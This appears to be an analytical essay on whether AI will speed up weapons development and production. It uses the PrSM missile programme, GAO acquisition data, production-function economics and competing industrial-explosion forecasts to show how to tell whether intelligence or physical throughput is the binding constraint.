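# How to tell whether AI is shortening the time it takes to design and produce weapons and other hardware

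## The stages from requirement to volume production, and how long they take now

A new weapon reaches soldiers only after a long series of steps, from writing the requirement through designing and testing the weapon to equipping factories. Much of that work is thinking, and AI already does some kinds of engineering thinking quickly and cheaply. Would weapons arrive much sooner if AI did most kinds?

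A major US weapon now takes about twelve years to go from the start of its programme to first useful service, which gives rivals plenty of time to notice it, copy it, prepare a defence or negotiate. If AI cut this to two or three years, the military balance between states could shift faster, because a state with better AI could use its lead to build an arsenal before anyone else had time to respond. Some researchers expect something like this. Others expect factories, machines, materials and testing to limit the pace, however capable the designers become.

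The disagreement is about two inputs. *Intelligence* here means the thinking work in engineering and production: design, analysis, planning and control, whether people or AI do it. *Physical throughput* is the rate at which machines, materials, energy, test sites and workers can turn out finished and accepted hardware. An engineer who decides how thick a rocket casing should be supplies intelligence. The press that forms the casing and the stand that holds the motor during a test firing contribute to physical throughput. AI adds to intelligence directly, but it raises physical throughput only by getting more out of existing plant or by planning new plant that somebody still has to build.

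### One missile, stage by stage

The Precision Strike Missile (PrSM) has recently passed through most of the stages from requirement to volume production, and the dates for many of them are public. Lockheed Martin makes this ballistic missile, which the US Army fires from its existing rocket launchers at targets 70 to more than 400 kilometres away.

The work begins with a requirement, which is a statement of what the weapon must do, and a contract with a firm to develop it. This stage can take years, and nearly all of it is thinking rather than building. Analysts compare targets, ranges and costs, officials argue over the results, and lawyers write terms. Calibre Defence's *PrSM Increment 2 in first flight test* traces the Precision Strike Missile programme, in one form or another, back to 2013. The first missile flew in December 2019.

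Design fills part of that gap. Engineers turn the requirement into drawings, simulations, code and a parts list. For PrSM, the Army wanted two missiles in a container that had held one of the older weapon, so engineers had to fit a motor, a warhead and guidance into a much tighter space. The physical work at this stage is small in scale. Engineers break samples of material, heat and shake components, and order parts that take a long time to arrive. AI would most obviously help at this stage, though cheaper code alone would save little. Software makes up less than 2 percent of PrSM's acquisition cost, according to the *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), the yearly audit of big weapons programmes that the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) carries out for Congress.

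The work becomes mostly physical at the prototype stage, when units are built to learn from. Lockheed Martin (2023) lists the tests for PrSM's prototypes: rocket motors fired on a stand at hot, cold and ordinary temperatures, warheads set off in a test arena, and six successful flights between December 2019 and November 2021. Engineers have to choose the tests and interpret the results, but the rest of the work uses up hardware. Defence Industry Europe's *Precision Strike Missile (PrSM) expanded U.S. Army long-range fires* gives an original plan of 51 missiles for testing and 2,422 for production. The six flights were on average four or five months apart. The dispute about AI depends on how that time was spent, but the dates aren't enough to tell whether it went on building the next missile, waiting for the test range or understanding the last flight.

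A first article is the first unit that comes out of the intended production process and passes a check against the full design. Skilled technicians can fit a prototype together by hand, but a first article has to be made with the tools, suppliers and work instructions that will later produce hundreds or thousands. Engineers therefore plan the process and the inspections, while toolmakers and machinists cut the tooling, run the parts and measure them. For PrSM, the closest public marker of this stage is the delivery of the first missiles for early service, though that batch may not have come off the final production line. GAO dates the start of this early fielding to September 2023, while Defence Industry Europe puts the first delivery, of four missiles, two months later in November.

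Testing and qualification then have to show that missiles from the production process work reliably, including when soldiers operate them. *Precision Strike Missile (PrSM)*, a report from DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent testing office, records the last eight production qualification tests between November 2024 and April 2025, a soldier trial in December 2024, and the formal operational test from May to September 2025. In the operational test, four missiles were fired at targets 200 kilometres away (Ames, 2025, *Soldiers Complete Successful Flight Test Series*). GAO reports failures in the first phase of testing, which officials said delayed the decision to start full-rate production by six months. Finding the cause of a failure is analytical work, but repeating the flight requires another missile, a crew and an empty range.

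The next stage, the factory ramp, lasts from the decision to build or expand a plant until the plant sustains its planned rate and quality. Planners lay out the production lines and look for bottlenecks. The manufacturer then needs buildings, machine tools, test equipment and trained workers, and every supplier goes through the same process on a smaller scale. In March 2026 Lockheed Martin (2026) announced an agreement with the Pentagon to quadruple PrSM production capacity, building on a $4.94 billion contract from the year before. Cranny-Evans (2026), in *PrSM*, pointed out that the announcement gave no production figures and that the agreement allows for a contract of up to seven years.

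Volume production is the steady output that follows. It needs intelligence for scheduling, quality control and small fixes, but nearly everything else that goes into it is labour, energy, propellant and parts. The Precision Strike Missile (PrSM) is still at the low end of volume production. Programme officials told GAO that they had delivered nearly 100 missiles and were speeding up delivery of more than 800 through fiscal year 2030.

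The last stage is fielding, when the military develops training and tactics for the weapon, and units receive it and practise moving, operating and maintaining it. Lockheed Martin's *PrSM Media Kit* gives 4 March 2026 as the day US Central Command confirmed the missile's first use in combat. That was about thirteen years after the earliest work, but only eight months after the missile formally entered production and three weeks before the agreement to quadruple its output. The stages overlap considerably, so adding up their lengths would overstate the total.

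### What the twelve-year figure measures

For US weapons in general, rather than PrSM alone, the usual baseline comes from GAO. Its July 2026 assessment covers 104 of the Pentagon's costliest programmes, with planned spending of more than $2.4 trillion, and puts the average time to deliver a capability at just over 12 years. That is the total time, although the title of Army Times' *Pentagon's top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026) could lead readers to take it for a delay.

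The time is measured from "program start" to initial operational capability. For most programmes, the starting point is the formal start of development, which the Pentagon calls milestone B. For a few, it is milestone A, when work on reducing technical risk begins. Initial operational capability is the point at which the weapon is available in its minimum useful form. Typically, some units have it by then and can operate and maintain it.

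So the average leaves out much of the time spent debating requirements and most of the time it takes to reach volume production. The second omission matters to anyone worried about a buildup, meaning a rapid, large rise in a state's output of weapons, because a country could halve the time to its first usable battery and still take as long as before to make its thousandth missile.

The number also rests on fewer programmes than the 104 suggests. Of those, 75 are major programmes of the conventional kind, and the average describes only the ones with usable dates:

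| Major programmes in the 2026 assessment | Number | Average time from start to initial capability |
|---|---|---|
| Already delivered an initial capability | 43 | 132 months (11 years) |
| Yet to deliver, with a planned date | 17 | 149 months (12.4 years), as forecast |
| No reported date, or a classified one | 15 | not included |

Pooling the 60 programmes with dates gives about 137 months, or 11.4 years, so "just over 12 years" is closer to the forecasts than to the record. The forecasts also look optimistic. GAO found eight programmes that had postponed tests, reviews or production decisions in the past year without moving the delivery date that depends on them. Six more were still working out new dates after long delays. GAO expects the average to rise.

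The average expected delivery time has been rising for a while. In 2024 GAO reported that the average programme yet to deliver was expected to take a little over 10 years. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) put the figure at almost 12 years, 18 months more than the year before. It has since risen much less, to just over 12 years. Some of the change comes from programmes joining and leaving the list each year, and the number of major programmes fell from 79 to 75 between the two latest assessments.

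AI could easily be speeding up development already without affecting this average. The programmes that have delivered took 11 years on average, so most of their design work happened before today's AI existed. A weapon begun in 2026 with the best available tools would count as a forecast until it reached the field. Even older digital methods are rare in this group. Only four of the 48 programmes that GAO examined for this had, or planned, a full digital twin, a virtual copy of the weapon that updates itself with data from the real one. The twelve-year figure is a fair baseline for later comparisons, but a poor way to detect recent changes.

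### The five-year pathway

The Pentagon has a faster route, called the middle tier of acquisition. Programmes on it are supposed to produce a working prototype or field a weapon within five years. The 23 largest programmes account for at least $49 billion of planned spending.

Many of them start with technology that is not ready. Engineers grade readiness on a nine-step scale, and GAO generally counts a technology as mature at step seven, when a prototype has worked in realistic conditions. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programmes entered the pathway with technology below step seven, some as low as step three or four.

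An immature technology has faults that nobody has found yet. Each fault has to turn up in a build or a test, go back to the designers and wait for the next build, so planners can't schedule the repairs in advance. A weapon with several such technologies also needs all of them to work together. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to 'struggle' with key weapons development timelines* reports from the audit that moving up a single step in maturity can take years. Shelby Oakley, who directs this work at the audit office, told Defense News, in an article that Army Times published, that programmes were using the pathway to mature technologies when its purpose is to prototype or field them: "This is why we are not seeing capabilities fielded any faster."

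The pathway worked for the F-15EX fighter, which entered with mature technologies and reached full-rate production within five years. The project to put new engines on the B-52 bomber also began on the pathway, but is now expected to take 14 years to reach an initial capability. The comparison makes the pathway look somewhat better than it is, because the F-15EX is an update of a fighter that has flown since the 1970s. Still, it suggests that a good part of what looks like slow engineering is time spent finding things out. AI might shorten the redesign in each round without shortening the building and testing.

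Other delays in the 2026 audit are easier to classify. Breaking Defense reports that a battery of Army hypersonic missiles is running at least six months late because the work standards for making the missile are missing or unclear. That is a shortage of intelligence, of a kind AI might well fix. A missile-warning satellite finished in January 2026 had to wait until at least October for a launch because the schedule was full, and a better design would not have changed that. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) attributes some delay to incentives rather than to either input: officials commit money early so as not to lose it to another programme, and often judge success by how much is spent.

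### Why people ask whether hardware will follow

Some very large software jobs already take far less time than they used to. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner moved Bun, a widely used program he created for running JavaScript code, from one programming language to another. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes supervising up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude at once as they translated 535,496 lines of code in 11 days, for about $165,000 in usage at list prices. Sumner, who works for Anthropic, estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, though he says the team would never have attempted the project by hand.

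The 11-day figure also depends on what counts as finished. It runs until the new code had passed every test and Sumner merged it into the main version. Eight weeks later the numbered release was still in preview, and the team had found and fixed 19 faults that the translation introduced. Even so, a year of skilled work took less than two weeks, which raises the question of how much a similar speedup would shorten the time it takes to design and produce a missile.

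Bun's existing test suite could check the new code automatically, an advantage that missiles lack. The suite ran more than 60,000 tests on one operating system alone, and the AI could fix a fault and run them again within hours. The PrSM missile entered production on the basis of 11 flight tests, each of which used up at least one missile.

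## What it means for an input to be the binding constraint

The missile-warning satellite was late in 2026 because it had to wait for a rocket, so the extra thinking of another hundred engineers would not have got it into orbit any sooner. The Army's hypersonic missile battery was also late, but poor work standards held it up, and a few more engineers might have got it ready sooner.

Economists call an input the *binding constraint* when a small increase from its current level would raise output more than a small increase in any other input. They find it by comparing *shadow prices*. An input's shadow price is the extra output gained from one more unit of it while everything else stays the same. OPM's *Why do we need diagnostics?*, a guide from a development consultancy, describes the same comparison for the constraints on a country's growth. An input can have a shadow price even if no money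 changes hands, and in a weapons plant the natural unit for that price is missiles.

A hypothetical plant fits one motor and one seeker (the sensor that finds the target) into each missile. Suppliers send it 30 motors and 20 seekers a month, and its assembly hall can handle 25 missiles, so the plant makes 20. An extra seeker each month would allow it to make one more missile, so the shadow price of a seeker is one missile. The shadow price of a motor is zero because an extra one would go unused.

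Seekers are the binding constraint only up to a point. Five extra seekers a month raise output from 20 to 25, but a sixth adds nothing because the hall is full. Even tripling the supply of seekers would therefore raise output by only a quarter. If the firm also enlarged the hall, motors would limit output to 30.

Several inputs can also bind at once. If the hall could handle only 20 missiles, neither an extra seeker nor extra room in the hall would add a missile on its own, but the two together would. Anyone who tested the inputs one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

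An input can be scarce, expensive or slow to make without being the binding constraint. A missile may need a few grams of a metal that only one mine produces, but if the firm has ten years' supply in stock, getting more won't speed up production. The guidance computer may be the most expensive part and still arrive in ample numbers, while a shortage of cheap bolts can stop the assembly line. A forging that takes eighteen months to make doesn't delay production if the firm ordered it two years ago, though it would start to if the army suddenly doubled its order.

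For a weapon still in development, the same reasoning applies to days saved instead of missiles produced. An input is binding if more of it would bring the finish date forward. Speeding up a step does this only if the step is on the critical path, the longest chain of dependent steps.

### How far thinking can stand in for machines

No number of motors makes up for a missing seeker. Thinking and machinery are usually less rigid than that, since a better design may need fewer hours of machining and a good simulation may spare a test. Economists often describe this partial give and take with the constant-elasticity production function:

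Y = [aI^r + (1 − a)K^r]^(1/r)

Here Y is output, I is intelligence and K is physical capital, such as machines and test stands. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much intelligence counts. The exponent r sets how easily one input can replace the other, but the *elasticity of substitution*, s = 1/(1 − r), is easier to interpret. If intelligence becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to physical capital, a cost-minimizing firm will raise its ratio of intelligence to physical capital by s percent. At s = 0, the inputs are needed in fixed proportions, like the motors and seekers in a missile. When s is very large, either input can replace the other almost entirely.

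Suppose a is 0.5 and I and K both start at 1, so Y is also 1. AI then raises I to 100 while K stays at 1.

With s = 0.5, r is −1. Raising 100 to the power −1 gives 0.01, the average of 0.01 and 1 is 0.505, and raising that to the power −1 gives 1.98, so a hundred times as much thinking yields about twice the output. With s = 2, r is 0.5. The square root of 100 is 10, the average of 10 and 1 is 5.5, and squaring that gives about 30. At s = 1, r is zero and the formula is undefined, but as s approaches 1, it approaches I^a × K^(1−a), which economists call the Cobb-Douglas function. That gives the square root of 100, or 10.

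| Elasticity s | Output if I doubles | Output if I rises 100-fold | Output if I rises without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.6 | 1.36 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 10 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 1.46 | 30 | no ceiling |

Below s = 1 there is a ceiling that no amount of intelligence can break, and a hundredfold rise already comes close to it.

The formula also shows that cheap AI would make machinery the binding constraint only if s is below 1. Units of thinking and machinery have no common scale, so it helps to compare the effect of 1 percent more of each. At the start, 1 percent more of either adds about 0.5 percent to output, whatever s is. After the hundredfold rise in I, with s = 0.5, 1 percent more physical capital adds nearly 1 percent to output, while 1 percent more intelligence adds 0.01 percent. With s = 2, 1 percent more intelligence still adds 0.9 percent, while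 1 percent more physical capital adds less than 0.1 percent.

So people who agree about how good AI will become can still disagree fifteenfold about what it will do to output, mostly because they disagree about s. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, reach much the same conclusion about the whole economy, using this function to combine a physical sector with an intelligence sector. They argue that economists who expect mild effects are implicitly treating the two sectors as complements (s below 1), and that AI experts who expect an explosion are treating them as substitutes (s above 1).

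The model needs a value for s, but no direct measurement exists. It uses 0.6, the middle of the range that earlier researchers estimated for capital and labour in US manufacturing, on the grounds that capital is more like a physical input and labour more like an intelligent one. This analogy is loose for a missile plant, where the technicians who cast propellant count as labour and the design software counts as capital.

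*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) instead assumes s = 1 for research and gives cognitive labour a weight of 0.7, roughly the share of US research spending that goes on labour. A hundredfold rise in cognitive labour would then multiply research effort by about 25. The 0.7 is based on data, but s = 1, which removes the ceiling, is an assumption.

The ceiling in the formula above also depends on the weight a. Kording and Marinescu give the physical side a weight of only 0.2, a value they chose for illustration. With s at 0.6, that raises the ceiling from 2.8 to about 11. A small weight on intelligence lowers it. With a weight of 0.02, roughly software's share of the cost of the PrSM missile, and s at 0.5, unlimited software would raise output by about 2 percent.

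### Why a measured value may not hold for large changes

It is hard to settle the matter by measuring s in a few factories, because different values of s give similar results when intelligence rises only modestly. The table's second column shows that when intelligence doubles, output rises by 33 percent if s is 0.5 and by 46 percent if s is 2. A late delivery of propellant could hide that difference in a plant's records. If intelligence rises a hundredfold, the same two values give outputs that differ by a factor of fifteen, so a small error in measuring s today becomes a huge error in the forecast.

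Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses the same formula and borrowed estimates for AI research, with computing power as the fixed input. Those estimates often come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, and the essay calls it "truly heroic" to extend them over several orders of magnitude. They also describe the effect of adding more workers, whereas AI may supply better and faster ones.

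The value of s may be higher when firms have time to adjust. A plant that gains a thousand good engineers can't do much with them in the first month, but over some years it can adopt production methods that use more thinking and less machinery. Forethought notes that long-run estimates of s tend to be higher.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model an economy in which every product requires many tasks, each of which can be done by people or machines. The tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so even an infinite supply of some of them leaves total output finite. But firms can move tasks from people to machines, which makes the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour differ from the elasticity between tasks. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87 percent of their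 productivity growth from then to 2023. If the same holds for weapons, AI that only improves designs may run into a low limit on output, while AI that lets robots take over assembly would raise that limit.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a separate study with a similar title, estimated s for computing power and cognitive labour in AI research and got very different results from two models. The baseline model made them strong substitutes. The alternative, which allows for the growing size of the experiments that matter at the frontier, put s near zero. Weapons testing looks more like the second case, because a qualification flight uses up a whole missile, though engineers also learn a good deal from testing small motors and single components. Even Forethought, which puts s for AI research between about 0.83 and 1, finds no clear counterpart in manufacturing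 to running experiments on a smaller scale.

Another way to judge a value of s is to look at the ceiling it implies. Forethought does this for AI research and rejects an s of about 0.7, because it would mean that unlimited researchers could speed up progress only sixfold, which Forethought considers implausibly low. For a missile plant, s = 0.6 with equal weights implies that even perfect design and planning would get less than three times the current output from today's machines and test sites. A production manager is more likely to have a view on that limit than on the value of r.

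### Four signs that an input binds

Since nobody can read a shadow price off a dial, economists who study poor countries look for its symptoms. Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner (2008), in *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice*, a guide they call a "mindbook", set out how to work out what is holding back a country's growth. Lippolis (2022), in *Diagnostics for Industrialisation*, lists the four tests that came out of this work. A constraint probably binds if its shadow price is high, if output moves when the constraint moves, if people are trying to get round it, and if those who need the input least do best. In arms production each of these would leave visible traces:

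| Test | If physical throughput binds | If intelligence binds |
|---|---|---|
| High shadow price | Machine-tool prices climb, backlogs lengthen and firms pay extra for early delivery | Engineers' wages rise faster than machinists' |
| Output moves with the constraint | Deliveries rise after a new motor plant or test stand opens | Deliveries rise after a firm adds engineers or AI tools to the same machines |
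| People try to get round it | Firms redesign around a scarce part or buy used machine tools | Firms reuse old designs, license foreign ones and rehire retired engineers |
| Those who need it least do best | Drones made from commercial parts grow faster than missiles that need special motors | Long-settled designs grow faster than new ones |

Any of these signs can mislead. Long-term contracts may fix the price of a part, so that a shortage leads to longer waits instead of higher prices. Engineers' wages may rise because software firms want the same people, even if design work isn't delaying any weapon. A redesign that avoids a scarce part may have been meant to save weight.

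The most direct evidence of whether an input is binding is how output changes when that input changes, because this is nearly the definition of a shadow price. But inputs rarely change one at a time. A motor plant, for example, tends to open just after a large order, along with a second shift and a new manager.

Comparing product types has a different weakness, because a product that needs more thinking can also need more physical work. On the Pentagon's five-year pathway, the F-15EX fighter did better than programmes with immature technology. That result fits equally well whether the binding constraint is intelligence or prototyping and testing, since new technology needs more of both.

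For this reason, Hausmann and colleagues treat the tests as symptoms in a medical diagnosis. Lippolis explains that the analyst starts with how likely the constraint was before seeing the symptom, then compares how often the constraint produces the symptom with how common the symptom is overall. Long machine-tool backlogs are weak evidence that machine tools are the binding constraint if backlogs are just as long in industries where output is growing freely, but stronger evidence if engineers' wages are flat and firms are looking for second-hand machines.

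Lippolis also reports a criticism from one economist, who asked why a government should remove one constraint completely when it might do better to halve two. Lippolis doubts that any method can predict which constraints will bind later. That is a problem for anyone watching for a buildup, because the signs show only what limits production at its current level, and they may no longer apply once a state has multiplied its missile output by ten.

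### Three awkward cases

Suppose AI improves a milling machine's schedule and cutting paths, so that the same machine makes a fifth more casings. The machine and the planning both had a positive shadow price beforehand, since a second machine would have raised output too. The gain is credited to intelligence if K is the number of machines, and to physical throughput if K is the number of good casings made per month. Either method works, but using both would count the gain twice.

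Better planning and control can raise a machine's output only so far. A machine that cuts for 60 percent of its working hours and spoils one part in ten spends 54 percent of those hours making good parts. Perfect planning and control would raise its output of good parts by a factor of 1.85, and any further gain would have to come from cutting faster. Kording and Marinescu argue more generally that smarter controllers can raise throughput and reduce scrap, but only within limits set by mechanics, safety and the balance of the production line.

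AI might also change the design so that it no longer needs the scarce input. Suppose a single press forms the steel casings for a missile, and AI designs a casing of wound carbon fibre that doesn't need the press. The shadow price of the press's time then drops to zero, even though nobody has built another press. The press was the binding constraint only for the old design, because a shadow price is defined with everything else held fixed, including the design.

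Whether an input binds therefore depends on how long people have to work around it, so a claim that presses limit missile production means little unless it specifies a time period. The AI may finish the new drawings in a week, but the firm then has to find winding machines, and the Army will want the new casing to pass separate firing and flight tests. Over six months, the drawings can hardly replace the press, so s is close to zero. Over five years, s could be much higher.

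In other plants neither input binds, because orders limit output. A plant that could make 40 missiles a month but has orders for 20 would gain nothing from better engineers or more machines. The signs are idle shifts, short delivery times and a rise in output soon after a new contract, before any new equipment could have arrived. Too few orders may have been one of the limits on PrSM production. The agreement to quadruple capacity came with the prospect of a long contract, and a firm has little reason to build a plant for missiles that no one has promised to buy. If deliveries jump in the next few years, some of the increase will be due to Pentagon funding.

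Lack of money can hold a plant back in two ways. If a supplier can't pay for propellant or a second shift, its machines sit idle, so finance binds and physical throughput doesn't. If it can't borrow to buy a machine that would raise output, physical throughput does bind, but only because finance does. One test would be to pay the supplier in advance and see whether deliveries rise. But Cheston, Cunningham and colleagues, in *Finance as the Binding Constraint to Growth*, report from more than a decade of such diagnoses that finance is often hard to rule out.

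Permits work more like orders. If a safety licence caps the amount of explosive on a site and the plant is already at the cap, adding a mixer or an engineer won't raise output unless the process can run with less explosive on hand. If the regulator raised the cap, output would rise with the same staff and machines.

One of these limits can also hide another. Lippolis cites an objection from the economists Aghion and Durlauf that growth diagnostics can't handle a case where an input has neither supply nor demand. For example, a town might have no missile orders and no trained machinists. Machinists' wages would be low and nobody would be advertising for machinists, so by the usual signs they would not be a constraint. The shortage would appear only after orders arrived.

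## What each view predicts that can be observed

People who study the effects of AI disagree about which shortages it would relieve. Some expect AI to raise output quickly because they think a shortage of intelligence is what limits output now. Others expect the speed of physical production to limit the gains. A third group expects the pace to depend on how fast firms and governments reorganise their work.

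Nearly all of these writers discuss whole economies, and none has published forecasts for missile plants, so anyone who wants predictions about weapons has to derive them from each argument's premises.

### Intelligence as the constraint

Davidson and Hadshar argue that early growth would be very fast in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. They assume AI can do people's cognitive work, and they expect the first gains to come from AI directing human workers, before robots can replace them. Workers would carry phones with cameras and microphones so the AI could watch them, advise them in real time and adjust the plans for the whole factory.

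*The Industrial Explosion* multiplies three gains. The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, so good direction might double output per worker. The top firms are about three times as productive as the average, so better planning might triple output again. Office workers who lost their jobs to AI could take up manual work, which might double the number of workers. Together these gains would multiply output by twelve, which the paper rounds to about tenfold. A version of the paper on a web forum says this would happen "within a few years".

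Two of these gains add labour but no machines. Twice as many workers can't get twice as many casings out of a press that already runs all day. Suppose better planning triples what the same workers and machines produce, and the other two gains together quadruple effective labour. In the constant-elasticity formula with equal weights and s = 0.5, four times the labour with the same machines gives 1.6 times the output, so the total gain is 4.8-fold. With s = 1, it is sixfold. The gains may also overlap, since the top firms probably have better workers and newer machines as well as better plans.

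Davidson and Hadshar allow that AI might direct people better than any firm does today, which would push the figure back up. A fivefold rise in a few years would still be an enormous buildup.

In Forethought's next stage, robots replace the human workers and build more robots. Forethought estimates that the number of robots could then double in about a year. One of its methods compares the value of what factories make with what the factories cost. US manufacturing in 2022 produced value equal to about half of its physical capital, so factories that made only factories could copy themselves in roughly two years. Forethought suggests that AI control might shorten this by a factor of two to four. The appendix's final estimate is more cautious than the main text's, with a doubling time "on the order of a few years". The world's stock of robots last took six years to double.

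### An economy that copies itself

Binder (2026), a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, gets a similar doubling time from much more detailed data in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. He starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do human work at a competitive cost, and argues that it could also operate robots, which would be cheap. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in six weeks. Physical output could then compound, because its main limit today is that nobody can manufacture workers.

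To find out how fast, Binder uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from every other. Companion tables record the equipment and buildings that each industry holds. He takes out the workers, adds the robots and chips that would replace them, and assumes that the economy reinvests everything it makes. He then looks for the fastest rate at which all the industries can grow together without any of them running short of supplies. His technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, describes a condition that amounts to this:

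x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x is each industry's yearly output. Ax is the part industries use up as supplies, Dx replaces worn-out equipment, and gBx is the new equipment they need to grow at rate g. With only one industry, the condition reduces to g = (1 − A − D)/B. If producing a dollar of output a year takes a dollar's worth of equipment, and each year uses up 30 cents of supplies and wears out 10 cents of equipment, then g is 0.6 a year and the economy doubles in about 14 months.

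For the real tables, Binder finds a rate of 0.56 a year at today's working hours, or a doubling time of 1.2 years. If every plant ran day and night, as in a wartime mobilization, the rate would be 0.79. Costlier mining and energy, together with the time needed to build factories, lower that to 0.59. If people also consumed part of the output, the doubling time might be a little over two years.

All these figures assume the production methods of 2017. Binder considers this cautious because firms designed those methods around human workers. When he lets the methods change, in the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the doubling time falls to between four and eight months. But even with 2017 methods, the calculation assumes robots and AI that can replace every worker, and those don't exist yet.

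The economy would also take time to reach full speed. Machinery is 1.1 percent of US output today and would have to be about 17 percent in the fastest-growing economy. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates that even on the quickest route between the two, energy output would take about four years to double after full automation. Machinery and metals output would double within months because it starts so small. Binder also expects machine tools to be in short supply at first and the prices of physical goods to rise. Weapons are a small part of the economy too, so a state might multiply its arms output well before its power supply had doubled.

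A calculation at the level of industries can miss a shortage of one particular part. Readers of the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that production of advanced chips would take too long to scale up. Binder answered that chips are a small share of the capital needed and that building more capacity can make up for long lead times, though he granted that a larger sector in the tables might hide a bottleneck. Such hidden bottlenecks matter more for weapons. For example, the tables include black powder in a broad category of chemicals. *The Primes Aren't the Real Bottleneck in U.S. Weapons Production* (Shalom, 2026) describes how an explosion in Louisiana in 2021 stopped the only American producer of black powder for nearly two years.

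### Physical throughput as the constraint

Sean Lavelle, a US Navy engineering officer, argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute that human intelligence is now the scarcest input at every step from idea to mass production. AGI would make intelligence abundant, he writes, and the scarce inputs would then be laboratories, production lines, test ranges and combat data. He reasons that general-purpose robots are still clumsy at the work that high-grade military hardware requires, and that reasoning cannot replace building and measuring a new material or engine to confirm that it works.

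Lavelle and Binder both think that human intelligence is scarce now, and in Binder's own calculation, too, physical capital is the limiting factor once labour is free. They disagree about how fast physical capital can grow.

Recent figures show that arms production is slow. *Is the Industrial Base on a Wartime Footing?*, a progress report from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives manufacturing lead times of 25 to 51 months for critical munitions that the United States used in its war with Iran. The Pentagon expects yearly capacity for one Patriot interceptor, the PAC-3 MSE, to rise from about 600 to 2,000 by 2030. Rare-earth magnets, which guided missiles need, come overwhelmingly from China.

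The underlying cause of long lead times may be too few past orders rather than a lack of machines or materials. *The Defense Industrial Base Is Not Maxed Out*, a paper by the consultancy BCG, calls shortages of materials and special components "symptoms rather than root causes" and points out that American suppliers have repeatedly raised output. If too few past orders are the root cause, lead times should shorten under the new long-term contracts, whatever happens with AI.

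James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, has a different answer to people who stress bottlenecks. In Small Wars Journal's *Humanity's Last Order* (2026), he writes that Ukraine makes eight million drones a year with an economy 1/125 the size of America's, so American industry on a war footing could make hundreds of millions without AGI. The comparison doesn't account for whether suppliers of motors and batteries could keep up. Still, a state can avoid some bottlenecks by choosing simpler weapons. CSIS finds that the Pentagon is moving that way, with munitions costing less than $600,000 each rising from about 49 percent of the units in its 2027 request to more than 70 percent of those it plans for 2031.

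Economists who expect slow growth often point to a different bottleneck. In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines improve quickly, and the scarce tasks are the ones that people still do. If AI continues past patterns of automation, they find growth of only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If it makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last of those tasks. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives an example that involves no manual work, in which computers invert matrices very quickly but people still decide which matrix to invert. So this research supports the physical view only if the tasks that take longest to automate are physical, such as casting propellant or inspecting a motor.

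Critics mostly dispute the timing. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the disagreement largely to how seriously each side takes such bottlenecks. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts much earlier automation and growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones and Tonetti's fastest case. Binder argues that a few tasks that resist automation would matter little. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. This assumes workers can switch jobs easily. A missile plant that needed more technicians to cast propellant would have to train them first, and training for hazardous work takes time.

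### Organisations as the constraint

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) set out four theses. They regard advanced AI as a transformative technology. They expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit its effects more than the progress of AI itself does. They value existing institutions as a source of stability but want serious reforms. They favour many defences against AI's risks, with more effort on making society resilient.

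Kapoor and colleagues' thesis about organisational change is the one that bears on weapons, and they illustrate it with medicine. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. Kapoor and colleagues ask whether regulators could make trials faster, perhaps by doing part of the testing in simulation, whereas sceptics about AI tend to stop at the bottleneck. For a missile, the same approach would mean finding out how many test flights the Army requires, who sets that number, and what evidence would persuade them to lower it.

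The idea builds on Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay that puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. Farrell and Shalizi's *AI as Social Technology*, also published by the Institute, takes a related position on government, arguing that even AGI doesn't promise a bureaucracy without people. GAO found that Pentagon officials commit money early to protect it from other programmes, which fits this view well because faster engineering would leave that incentive in place.

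Binder replies that slow adoption can delay an industrial explosion but not prevent it. He argues that firms would need less time to adapt to AGI than to a new kind of machine, because AGI would be more like a supply of skilled workers. If one place banned the robots, another would build them and grow rich. He considers a few years of delay negligible compared with the uncertainty about whether AGI comes in 2030 or 2050.

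Competition of that kind is weaker in arms production. A missile maker can't escape the Pentagon's test rules by moving to Texas. A delay of a few years also gives a government watching a rival's arsenal time to respond.

### How much an observation should count

The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly an observation favours one view over another. It is the probability of the observation if the first view is right, divided by its probability if the rival view is right. Multiplying the odds on the first view by this ratio gives the new odds.

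Suppose an analyst thinks the physical view is four times as likely as the intelligence view. She gives the output of existing machines a 50 percent chance of doubling within five years if intelligence is the bottleneck, and a 5 percent chance if physical throughput is. Doubling is therefore ten times as likely under the intelligence view. If it happens, the odds on that view rise from 1:4 to 10:4, or a probability of about 71 percent if those are the only two possibilities.

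If output doesn't double, the ratio is 0.5 divided by 0.95, or about 0.53, and the odds fall only to about 1 to 8. She would therefore learn much more from seeing output double than from not seeing it.

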